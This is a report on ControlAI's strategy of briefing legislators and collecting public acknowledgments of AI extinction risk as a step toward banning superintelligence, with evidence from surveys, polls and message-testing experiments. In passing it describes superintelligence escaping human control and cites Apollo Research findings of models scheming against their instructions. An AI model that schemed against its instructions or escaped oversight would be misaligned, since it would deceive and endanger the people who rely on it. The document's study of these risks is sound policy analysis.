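# Getting Lawmakers to Acknowledge AI Extinction Risk in Public as a Route to Banning Superintelligence

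## A strategy of public acknowledgment first and a ban second

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligent AI because they think it could kill everyone, and they believe the first step is for lawmakers to acknowledge that risk in public. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded in 2023, has taken this idea furthest. Its staff brief legislators in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany. It argues that enough lawmakers should first state on the record, under their own names, that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and that the ban would come later, mostly through other people's work.

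### Superintelligence and extinction risk

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, but campaigners and legislators define it differently. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reserves the word for "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, defines it much more broadly. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Two lawmakers who both oppose "superintelligence" may therefore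 oppose quite different things.

A ban here means a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, in one country or by treaty. Binding regulation is weaker, since it may allow development under rules.

Extinction risk is the possibility that superintelligence, once out of human control, kills everyone. This could happen even if the AI had no malice. In a written statement for the US Senate, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that humans have caused a mass extinction of other species over the last 10,000 years without any hostility towards them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. An AI much smarter than people, with somewhat different goals, would be in the same position relative to humans. To avoid that, developers would have to make it want what people want, which Bourgon thinks requires at least a deep understanding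 of how such systems work. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

Other experts disagree. Some doubt that today's language models can ever grow into superintelligence, or think it is decades away, and others expect it and have plans for building it safely. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's fullest account of its strategy, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour acknowledge this disagreement. They make the narrower claim that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid extinction that experts can agree on. This is nearly a tautology. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny or the benefits are enormous can accept it and still want to build superintelligence.

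The case for this strategy does not depend on MIRI's pessimism. The same plan appeared on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, and one commenter put the chance of doom at only 1 to 5 percent. The commenter valued the potential loss at a single year of world output, about $111 trillion. That gave an expected loss of $1.1 to $5.5 trillion, which the commenter compared with the less than $1 billion the world spends on such risks. The calculation is crude, but it explains why people with modest estimates of the risk may still back the campaign.

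### The chain of steps

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an activity should lead, step by step, to a goal. Its use is that each step can fail separately, so a critic can say which one looks weak. ControlAI drew up its own by working backwards from an international ban to the meetings its staff hold this week. Read forwards, it runs like this:

1. Campaigners tell lawmakers about the risk. They do it in briefings, meetings with a lawmaker or staff at which they explain the danger and the policy they propose. Miotti and his co-authors count more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them.
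2. Some of these lawmakers acknowledge the risk by name. At the end of the briefing the campaigner asks for an endorsement of a short campaign statement. A lawmaker who agrees becomes a signer, and may go on to give a speech or write an article.
3. The names become common knowledge. ControlAI publishes them, so that every lawmaker can see who has signed and knows that colleagues and journalists can see it too. The next signature then takes less nerve.
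4. Governments feel pressure from many sides. Ministers and officials negotiate treaties, and in ControlAI's view they seldom take up bold causes unprompted. They respond to colleagues and family, to the news, to polls and coming elections, and to a legislature that can withhold money or vote them out.
5. States negotiate a ban. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, hopes for a critical mass of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war and that enforce a prohibition with inspections, monitoring and sanctions.

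In the third step, common knowledge is a technical term meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. Suppose a plumber finds that the boiler in a block of flats is dangerous and emails all ten tenants. If the plumber hides the addresses, each tenant knows about the boiler but not whether the neighbours do, and a tenant who would withhold rent only if others did too keeps paying. If the addresses are visible, each tenant also knows that the others know, and that they know it of one another. This makes a tenants' meeting much more likely, even though nobody has learned anything more about the boiler. A published list of signers resembles the email with visible addresses. Miotti describes the aim in nearly these terms, as people knowing "that other people know about this risk".

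The essay *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI* goes further, suggesting that common knowledge can sometimes be enough for people to coordinate without formal rules. ControlAI's staff, however, want a treaty, and regard common knowledge as one of the things that could make governments seek one.

Campaigners have far more control over the start of this chain than over its end. They can hold the meetings, ask for the signatures and publish the names. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), which has a co-author from a group that collaborates with ControlAI, describes this part as a funnel from outreach through briefing, sign-up and public statement to parliamentary action. It finds that the UK campaign, with 125 signers by May 2026, has had some results even at the last stage. Evidence for the fourth and fifth steps is much thinner. More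 than 70 MPs and peers asked the UK government to back a bill for a ban, and it declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). For the fifth step there are drafts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current, safe AI.

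Miotti and colleagues estimate the chance that every step of the strategy succeeds at about 10 percent on a budget of $50 million a year and about 30 percent on $500 million, and they admit in a footnote that these numbers are mostly gut feeling. One of them explained on LessWrong that two of the authors had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. The same author had first listed barriers and given each a probability conditional on clearing the earlier ones, but gave up the formal calculation because a longer list always lowers the product.

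The footnote lists six barriers. One is making the issue one of the ten most salient in the US and in two or three other major countries. Another is getting both the US and China to join the ban, or building a coalition strong enough to deter whoever stays out. If the six were equally hard, a 10 percent chance of clearing them all would require about a 68 percent chance of clearing each (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10), which looks too high for the China barrier. A commenter fairly asked why the larger budget should give a 30 percent chance of success and not 3 or 0.3 percent. The figures are best read as a measure of the authors' hopes.

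### From an experts' statement to a plan for legislators

ControlAI's campaign follows the model of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which also collected names to make a fear respectable. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority alongside ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously.

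Almost no legislators signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. The US congressman Ted Lieu did, and according to lgonza he was still the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed any such statement when ControlAI began writing to UK parliamentarians in December 2024. Miotti and his co-authors credit the 2023 statement with helping their work, but most of the lawmakers they met had never heard of it. Those who learned of it were not much impressed by a single signature, since they would expect someone who feared the annihilation of humanity to bring it up constantly. A lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement once and never mentions the subject again invites the same doubt.

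ControlAI published *The Direct Institutional Plan* in March 2025 to carry the method into legislatures. It has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The list includes:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
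- licences for advanced AI development.

Campaigners then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each to take a stance on these policies. ControlAI wrote the plan so that any citizen or organisation could follow it independently. Countries would pass the measures at home first, then build pressure for a treaty. To support the plan, the group cited a UK pilot of under three months in which more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed signed.

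The plan is deliberately simple because it assumes that policymakers have not acted for one reason, which is that hardly anyone has told them plainly what the experts fear. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from outside the group, also supports this view. It argues that good safety practices already exist, but governments and companies do not apply them because awareness is low.

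### Why awareness has to be both widespread and specific

Miotti and his co-authors make two claims about the awareness they need, and treat both as indispensable.

Public acknowledgment has to be pervasive because a ban would have serious drawbacks. The strategy's proponents say that a ban would significantly slow general-purpose AI, that a country would lose economic and military advantages, and that governments might have to bribe or punish the countries that held out. An executive will accept these drawbacks only if the demand for a ban seems to come from everywhere. If it comes from one small faction, the proponents expect "a strong immune reaction", in which the rest of the government ignores or purges the faction.

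Supporters of this strategy want lawmakers to acknowledge extinction risk in particular because the costs of a ban tempt everyone towards half-measures. An official who vaguely dislikes AI can settle for a rule on something else, and supporters think only the belief that superintelligence would end human life is strong enough to prevent that compromise. They cite environmentalism as a warning because, in their view, it took in anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. ControlAI, which once campaigned against deepfakes, has accordingly worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

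The two requirements are in tension, because movements usually grow by taking in people with other grievances. ControlAI argues that it doesn't need side issues to recruit people, because almost everyone wants to live.

Some critics accept that officials can learn about the danger but worry about how they will respond. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that warnings about AI risk led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Politicians might likewise decide to build the technology, for military use. One of the plan's authors replied that Sam Altman, a career entrepreneur, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, were continuing in their existing lines of work, whereas democratic governments spread decisions over many people, which should favour caution. This only partly answers the worry because, as another commenter noted, democratic governments also built atomic weapons. Officials who believe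 AI will be immensely powerful have a reason to race unless they also believe that nobody, including them, will control it, which is a reason to stop. This gives ControlAI a second motive for insisting on the word "extinction".

### The main objections, and who makes them

Four objections come up most often:

- The pledges may be cheap talk, which costs a politician nothing and binds him to nothing.
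- Signers may not understand the technology well enough to tell a policy that would work from one that only sounds strict.
- A single demand about extinction may be too narrow for a public that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.
- Pledges may attach the issue to one party and so provoke the other into opposing it.

ControlAI calls its US work strictly non-partisan, but *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) found that the left wing of the Democratic Party was leading the push for a ban in Congress.

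ControlAI's natural allies are the researchers at MIRI, who also want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and the legislators behind the US and UK ban bills reported in Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Reason objects that a ban would punish people for AI that exists today. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is friendlier, and stresses that ordinary anxieties about AI connect with the fear of losing control of it. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, also wants serious safety policy but thinks a popular campaign would do more harm than good, because it would cling to outdated demands, other causes would capture it, and its excesses would discredit the experts. He objects to a mass movement, not to expert advocacy, so his criticism applies mainly to the fourth step of ControlAI's chain, where the public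 has to join in, and much less to a private meeting with a member of parliament.

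## Why lawmakers have not spoken about extinction risk

Lawmakers' silence about extinction risk has at least four plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions. ControlAI assumes lawmakers are silent only because nobody has told them about the risk, in which case a briefing would solve the problem. But a briefing does little for a lawmaker who heard the argument years ago and thinks it is wrong, or for one who believes it and expects ridicule for saying so.

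| Why the lawmaker is silent | What one would observe | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has told them | They ask basic questions, don't know that experts are worried, and often change position after one meeting | A briefing |
| They worry privately but think colleagues don't | In an anonymous poll many admit to worry, and most guess that few others share it | Showing them the true figure |
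| They have heard the case and reject it | They can restate the argument and say which step fails; more meetings change little | Better evidence on that step, or nothing |
| They accept the case but fear the cost of speaking | They agree in the meeting, decline to sign, and mention party, press or voters | Making it cheaper to speak |

### Evidence that nobody told them

Few of the lawmakers ControlAI met knew of the 2023 expert statement. García Martínez briefed UK parliamentarians from all parties for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their experience was mostly of using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. Their offices rarely have anyone with time to study the subject, because an MP has three to five staff, many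 of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Technology firms often lobby parliamentarians about AI's benefits, and several parliamentarians told García Martínez that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

An older poll by an outside firm supports this. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, only 23 percent of the UK MPs surveyed felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society.

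Most lawmakers therefore knew little, but it is harder to say whether ignorance kept them silent. Those who accept an invitation to hear about AI risk are not a random sample, since a lawmaker who already thinks the idea is nonsense will probably ignore the invitation. A lawmaker may also have read about dangerous AI in a newspaper without having heard of one particular statement. Some offices in Washington, moreover, heard the case early. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that one of the two had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023 alone.

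Miotti and colleagues blame experts for lawmakers' ignorance of extinction risk. They describe a hearing at which a US senator asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he had jobs in mind when he said that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment. A politician who watched that exchange could reasonably conclude that Altman's remark about extinction was not meant literally.

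### Alfour's pipeline and the dispute over persuasion

Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's plan and co-wrote its $50 million proposal, divides the work into four steps:

1. Attention: getting people to listen, through advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians.
2. Information: telling them what is happening, which for politicians means a briefing in person.
3. Persuasion: getting them to care.
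4. Action: getting them to do something about it.

Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step because people already care about staying alive, so ControlAI mostly skips it. In his view, most organisations that work on AI policy treat persuasion as the hard part, and therefore worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme. He finds the other three steps difficult. Action is hard because a single representative has little power, and campaigners must work out what each one could usefully do.

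His evidence is that policy experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, but more than a hundred UK lawmakers then endorsed a statement about all three. García Martínez heard the same warning before the campaign began, and it was wrong.

A reader on LessWrong replied that some political actions are fake and others are real. In the reader's view, attention and information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires lawmakers to accept the worldview behind it. The reader added that many important people seemed to have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and that more would have changed if its argument were easily persuasive. Alfour answered that calling the laws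 "real" is only hindsight, because the statements already exist and the laws do not. He asked what makes an action real besides being difficult, because he hopes to lead lawmakers through a series of increasingly difficult public acts.

Alfour and the critic partly mean different things by persuasion. Alfour means getting people to care about extinction, and he is surely right that this takes no effort. The critic means convincing them that extinction is likely enough to justify an expensive law. A lawmaker can care about everyone dying, accept that some eminent scientists are afraid, sign a statement for that reason, and still put the chance at one in ten thousand. That lawmaker will vote against the ban when a minister explains what it would cost. Alfour's results do not address this point, because signing is too easy to show whether a lawmaker believes the claim or is merely willing to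 defer to famous names.

### Lawmakers who heard the case and rejected it

Some lawmakers and staffers reject the argument after hearing it, and García Martínez recorded their reasons. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks. Others suspected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. Some assumed that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme against its makers. A few were defeatist and asked how a state that cannot get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something this powerful.

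These objections need different answers. Evidence can change the view that AI is feeble, and García Martínez shows lawmakers research by Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, in which models schemed against their instructions. To answer the suspicion about chief executives, she points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. Defeatists are harder to answer because they accept that the technology is dangerous but doubt that government can do anything. More warnings may only make them more pessimistic, so they need to see a policy that could work.

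Her list probably understates the disagreement. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the idea is stupid, and advises campaigners to watch whether they act afterwards, for example by making an introduction or sponsoring an event.

Lawmakers also hear experts disagree. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. A lawmaker could understand everything said at such a meeting and still leave unconvinced. Persuading them would take an argument for why Atkinson is wrong.

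### What surveys of legislators can tell us

An anonymous survey could separate the four explanations by asking legislators whether they have heard the argument, how likely they think extinction is, how many colleagues they think agree with them, and what they think would happen to them if they said so publicly.

The surveys that exist are small and mostly concern other matters:

- In March 2026 a recurring anonymous poll of the Ohio legislature asked six questions about AI. Forty members replied, and most of them use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).
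- Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covers a poll in which 57 percent of House and Senate staffers wanted a combination of federal and state rules.
- Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 percent. They asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks and which rules legislators prefer.

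None of these figures measures belief in extinction risk.

A closer substitute is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. More than half put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they personally found acceptable, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. Few respondents were legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology counted 17 percent who had been in Congress as a member, on staff or in a support agency.

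Still, the result suggests that lack of information is not the only obstacle. Of these respondents, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they already knew the subject. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, write in the foreword that the community had largely reached the right conclusion, but that this had not been enough to get its institutions to act.

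### How badly politicians misjudge what others think

Informed and worried people may keep quiet because each believes the others are not worried, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody appears to have measured this among lawmakers on AI, but political scientists have measured a related error and found that politicians misjudge public opinion by a large margin.

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 US politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians of both parties dramatically overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Advisers do not reliably correct such mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional staffers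 and found that they also systematically misjudged constituents' opinions.

Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, studied second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe. They used six surveys conducted in the US and China between 2014 and 2016. The surveys covered the general public, international relations scholars and just over a hundred congressional staffers. Nearly everywhere, people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, and people who did not hold those views underestimated by more. In one survey, 64 percent of Americans thought the US would meet its targets under a 2014 climate accord with China. Those who thought so guessed that 59 percent of Americans agreed, while those who doubted it guessed 40 percent. Among the staffers, both supporters and opponents of regulating carbon dioxide underestimated support for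 it.

To test a correction, the researchers also told a random part of a national sample that 98 percent of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. Support for the accord rose by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a small but statistically significant increase. Part of the effect came through a change in respondents' estimates of how many Chinese people expected their own government to comply. A ban on superintelligence would also depend on China, so if the Chinese public is worried about superintelligence, campaigners might get a similar small gain by telling Americans how worried it is.

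The analogy with AI is imperfect because these researchers measured beliefs about voters, whereas pluralistic ignorance in a parliament concerns beliefs about colleagues. Lawmakers meet their colleagues every day and may judge them better. They may also be right that few of their colleagues worry about extinction, in which case publishing the true figure would discourage the worried minority. Campaigners should therefore run the anonymous poll before they tell anyone that colleagues secretly agree.

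Lawmakers' beliefs about voters are easier to correct, because polls exist. García Martínez shows parliamentarians a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of the UK public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters backed Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. Such polls measure agreement with a proposal the pollster has just described, so they do not show that anyone would change their vote over it.

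### Kuran and the cost of speaking

*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, is the standard account of people who hide what they think. Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants under perceived social pressure. It differs from ordinary lying because the aim is to manage what others think one wants, and from silence because the person may voice the opposite view. When enough people do it, it helps cause pluralistic ignorance, in which the opinion everyone sees in public is one that few hold privately.

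In Kuran's model people choose what to say in public by weighing three things. One is the effect of their words on what the group decides. Another is their reputation, since others reward or punish them for the view they express. The third is the satisfaction of being honest, or the discomfort of not being. Put as an inequality, a person who privately favours a policy speaks up when

*pV + E > R*

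where *V* is the value of the policy to them, *p* the amount by which their speaking raises its chances, *E* the satisfaction of honesty and *R* the loss of reputation. One voice among millions changes almost nothing, so *p* is close to zero and people mostly weigh *E* against *R*. Because *R* shrinks as others speak, the model can also produce a preference cascade, in which each speaker makes it easier for the next.

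The first term is a problem when the policy is meant to prevent extinction. To someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, *V* is enormous, and a member of a 650-seat House of Commons has more influence than an ordinary citizen, so embarrassment should not keep that person silent. A lawmaker who agrees in private and says nothing probably thinks that speaking is useless, or does not quite believe in the risk. Yet some people do seem to believe in it and stay silent. Miotti and colleagues say that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction, organise much of their lives around it, and talk about it at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, but say nothing in public.

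There is little evidence that lawmakers hide their views for fear of the consequences, partly because people who do so seldom admit it. A rough check is to compare MPs with peers, who do not face voters. If fear of voters were the main obstacle, MPs should be scarce among the signers. A critic of ControlAI on LessWrong counted 35 MPs among its first 112 signers, or 31 percent. MPs had made up just over a third of the people García Martínez briefed. These similar proportions suggest that elections deter few of those who agree to a meeting, although the mix of people briefed may have changed after her count. Party discipline and ridicule would deter MPs and peers alike, so this comparison cannot show whether either matters.

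García Martínez noticed that lawmakers who back a campaign must be able to explain why to constituents and journalists, and will be reluctant to speak about it if they cannot repeat the argument. She therefore gives them short, memorable lines, such as that AI is "grown, not built". This is easier than changing anybody's reputation, and it would help a lawmaker who is afraid of looking foolish as much as one who had never heard the argument.

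The silence in Washington partly broke in September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. Within days, growing numbers of US lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that one House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The warning was old, since the head of Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement. Perhaps these lawmakers had never noticed it before, which would fit Alfour's explanation, or perhaps they had, and the headlines made it safe to speak about it. However, a lawmaker can call for new rules without saying that AI might kill everyone.

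## Choosing between one demand and a broader agenda

Lawmakers who are ready to speak about AI still need something to say and something to ask for. ControlAI gives them one risk to talk about, extinction, and one policy to ask for, a ban on superintelligence. It leaves jobs, deepfakes and bias to other groups, and values safety testing or licensing only as steps towards the ban.

Whether to argue from extinction risk and whether to demand a ban are separate choices, though people tend to attack or defend them together. Someone can fear extinction and ask for less than a ban. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years", then recommended independent monitors inside AI companies. Conversely, Sterri and Skjelbred, writing in the journal *Philosophy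 of AI*, want a ban on risky AI research but count on workers' fear of losing their jobs for much of the political support.

### Why speak of only one risk

ControlAI came to this position after trying the alternative. Between October 2023 and mid-2024 it ran three short campaigns in succession, including the one against deepfakes, which Miotti and colleagues still regard as sincere and are proud of. Alfour recalls that the short campaigns were a way to get funding started, and that later conventional advocacy left staff unsure how much of what happened was due to their work.

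A critic on LessWrong also accused the deepfake campaign of relying on cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that ControlAI cared about deepfakes mostly because rules against them would slow AI down. Alfour rejected both charges. Still, any group that fears extinction and campaigns about something else invites this suspicion, and a lawmaker who shares it may refuse the next meeting. A group can avoid this problem by talking only about extinction.

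ControlAI mainly argues that people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. The fight over data centres illustrates this. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose new data centres, mostly because of water use, electricity bills, noise and damage to the landscape. A company can settle with these groups by building elsewhere or paying for its own power, and then train any AI it wants. It has no similar concession to offer people who think the AI itself will kill everyone.

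A narrow demand might also keep the campaign cheap, but Miotti and his co-authors are too hopeful about this. They put US spending at roughly $400 million on abortion campaigns in 2024, $185 million on marijuana legalisation and $220 million on Proposition 22 in California, and say such fights are expensive because each side has to outspend the other. They expect a fight over extinction to be much less expensive, since hardly anyone wants extinction. But a ban would destroy a great deal of expected profit, and firms will pay to fight a law that threatens their business, whatever the campaigners' reasons for wanting it. Most of the Proposition 22 money came from app companies that wanted to keep their drivers as contractors, and a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz already exists.

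ControlAI's way of measuring work keeps staff on the subject. Managers count a lawmaker's speech or article only if it refers to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence and ControlAI had briefed the lawmaker beforehand. The UK total was 21 when Miotti and colleagues wrote. Time staff spend promoting concern about job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons counts as failure. The rule is clear enough that inexperienced staff can work without anyone checking their judgment, and it makes the organisation unlikely to drift to other issues. However, ControlAI doesn't learn whether a different message would have worked better, because staff aren't allowed to try one.

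Supporters of a single demand and supporters of a broader agenda both cite the environmental movement. ControlAI complains that the movement took in everyone who felt warmly about nature. Besides criticizing it over nuclear power, ControlAI argues that ties to anti-capitalist groups led environmentalists to oppose carbon capture and market-based climate policy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with uniting many different groups, partly by connecting immediate harms such as traffic pollution to the distant harm of climate change.

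Both accounts could be right. Miotti and his co-authors concede that environmentalism is "enormously salient", and object only to what it did with the attention. If they are both right, a broad agenda gets a movement noticed but loosens its control over its demands, and a movement that stays narrow to keep that control may never get noticed. Their own plan needs both attention and control, because they have to make the issue salient and keep the public debate about a ban from becoming distracted or confused.

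### What moves the public to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies social movements, published a trial that counts against the extinction message. Its Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, had explained that polls show most people worry about AI and want stricter rules, but few join a group or attend a protest. The researchers wanted to know which harms lead worried people to act.

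A preregistered experiment with 3,467 British adults randomised what participants read and tested eleven harms. Participants' willingness to act was then measured and combined into an index, on which environmental harm scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative and that the 14 does not mean 14 percent of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study recorded some behaviour as well as stated intentions.

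The exact order of the harms is less reliable than the gap between top and bottom. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 315 people read about each harm. With a petition rate near 25 percent, two groups of that size would have to differ by about seven percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Harms ranked next to each other could easily swap places if the study were repeated. Extinction's last place looks more reliable, because *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, also found existential risk to be the weakest theme.

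Three other results from the trial matter for campaigners:

- Job loss is the harm people mention first when nobody prompts them, yet it moved them to act only moderately. A campaigner who picked issues from opinion polls would choose badly.
- Anger predicted action and anxiety did not. Feeling close to the harm and being concerned for other people also predicted it.
- Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

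The finding on warfare runs against a fear among ControlAI's staff. They worry that talking about other harms will distract people from extinction risk, but here a different subject led people towards it. Perhaps readers can picture a war, whereas a bare statement that superintelligence could kill everyone gives them no idea how. A campaign could use this without broadening its agenda, by explaining step by step how people might lose control of AI and die.

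The finding on anger helps explain why so few people protest against a risk that most Americans fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (September 2026) reported that fear was widespread, yet PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on this risk, drew only about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London that February. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data centre in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is loose, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching, but it is consistent with the public fearing extinction without being angry at anyone in particular about it.

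Opinion may also have changed since the trial, because its participants answered about eight months before the Anthropic researchers' warning of September 2026 put extinction in the headlines. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial since then, or to have run a similar one on a representative US sample.

### Whether lawmakers respond as the public does

Unlike a member of the public reading a text on a screen, a lawmaker in a briefing can ask the campaigner questions, get answers, and receive a specific request in person at the end. According to Miotti and colleagues, about half of the UK lawmakers they briefed went on to support the campaign. Legislators' jobs also include protecting other people from distant dangers, so the distance may put them off less than it does voters, though no one has tested this.

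A sign-up rate of one in two shows that the extinction message can work on lawmakers who accept a meeting, but not that it works better than another message would have. To test that, campaigners could choose at random whether each briefing opens with extinction or with, say, AI in warfare, and then ask every lawmaker to sign the same statement. With 75 lawmakers in each group and a sign-up rate near 50 percent, they could detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. ControlAI has briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, so it could have run this experiment.

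The trial bears directly on the public part of ControlAI's plan. The organisation has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2 percent of them act when it asks them to contact a lawmaker. It thinks a $50 million budget could raise the number of supporters to 2 million in a year. At the same rate, each appeal would produce about 40,000 messages, or roughly 90 for each of the 435 districts in the US House of Representatives. ControlAI would concentrate them in a few states, which would help. But the number of messages still depends on the response rate, and extinction did worst at getting people to act in the trial.

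Broader messages have a drawback too, because they can attract people who don't support a ban on superintelligence. The petition in the trial asked for AI regulation in general, and someone who signs it after reading about water use may have no interest in a ban. Other people would join a broader campaign but never ControlAI's in its present form. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who considers extinction risk massively overblown, would refuse to join a movement about it but would join one about harms that are already visible. This person would add to the numbers at a march but might then vote against the ban.

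### Whether extinction talk crowds out other harms

Some researchers who study bias, misinformation or AI's effects on work think speculation about extinction distracts people from harms that are happening now, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, a lawmaker who signs an extinction statement may become less useful on other issues, and groups that work on present harms have reason to oppose the campaign.

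Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how important those outcomes would be.

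Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the much larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

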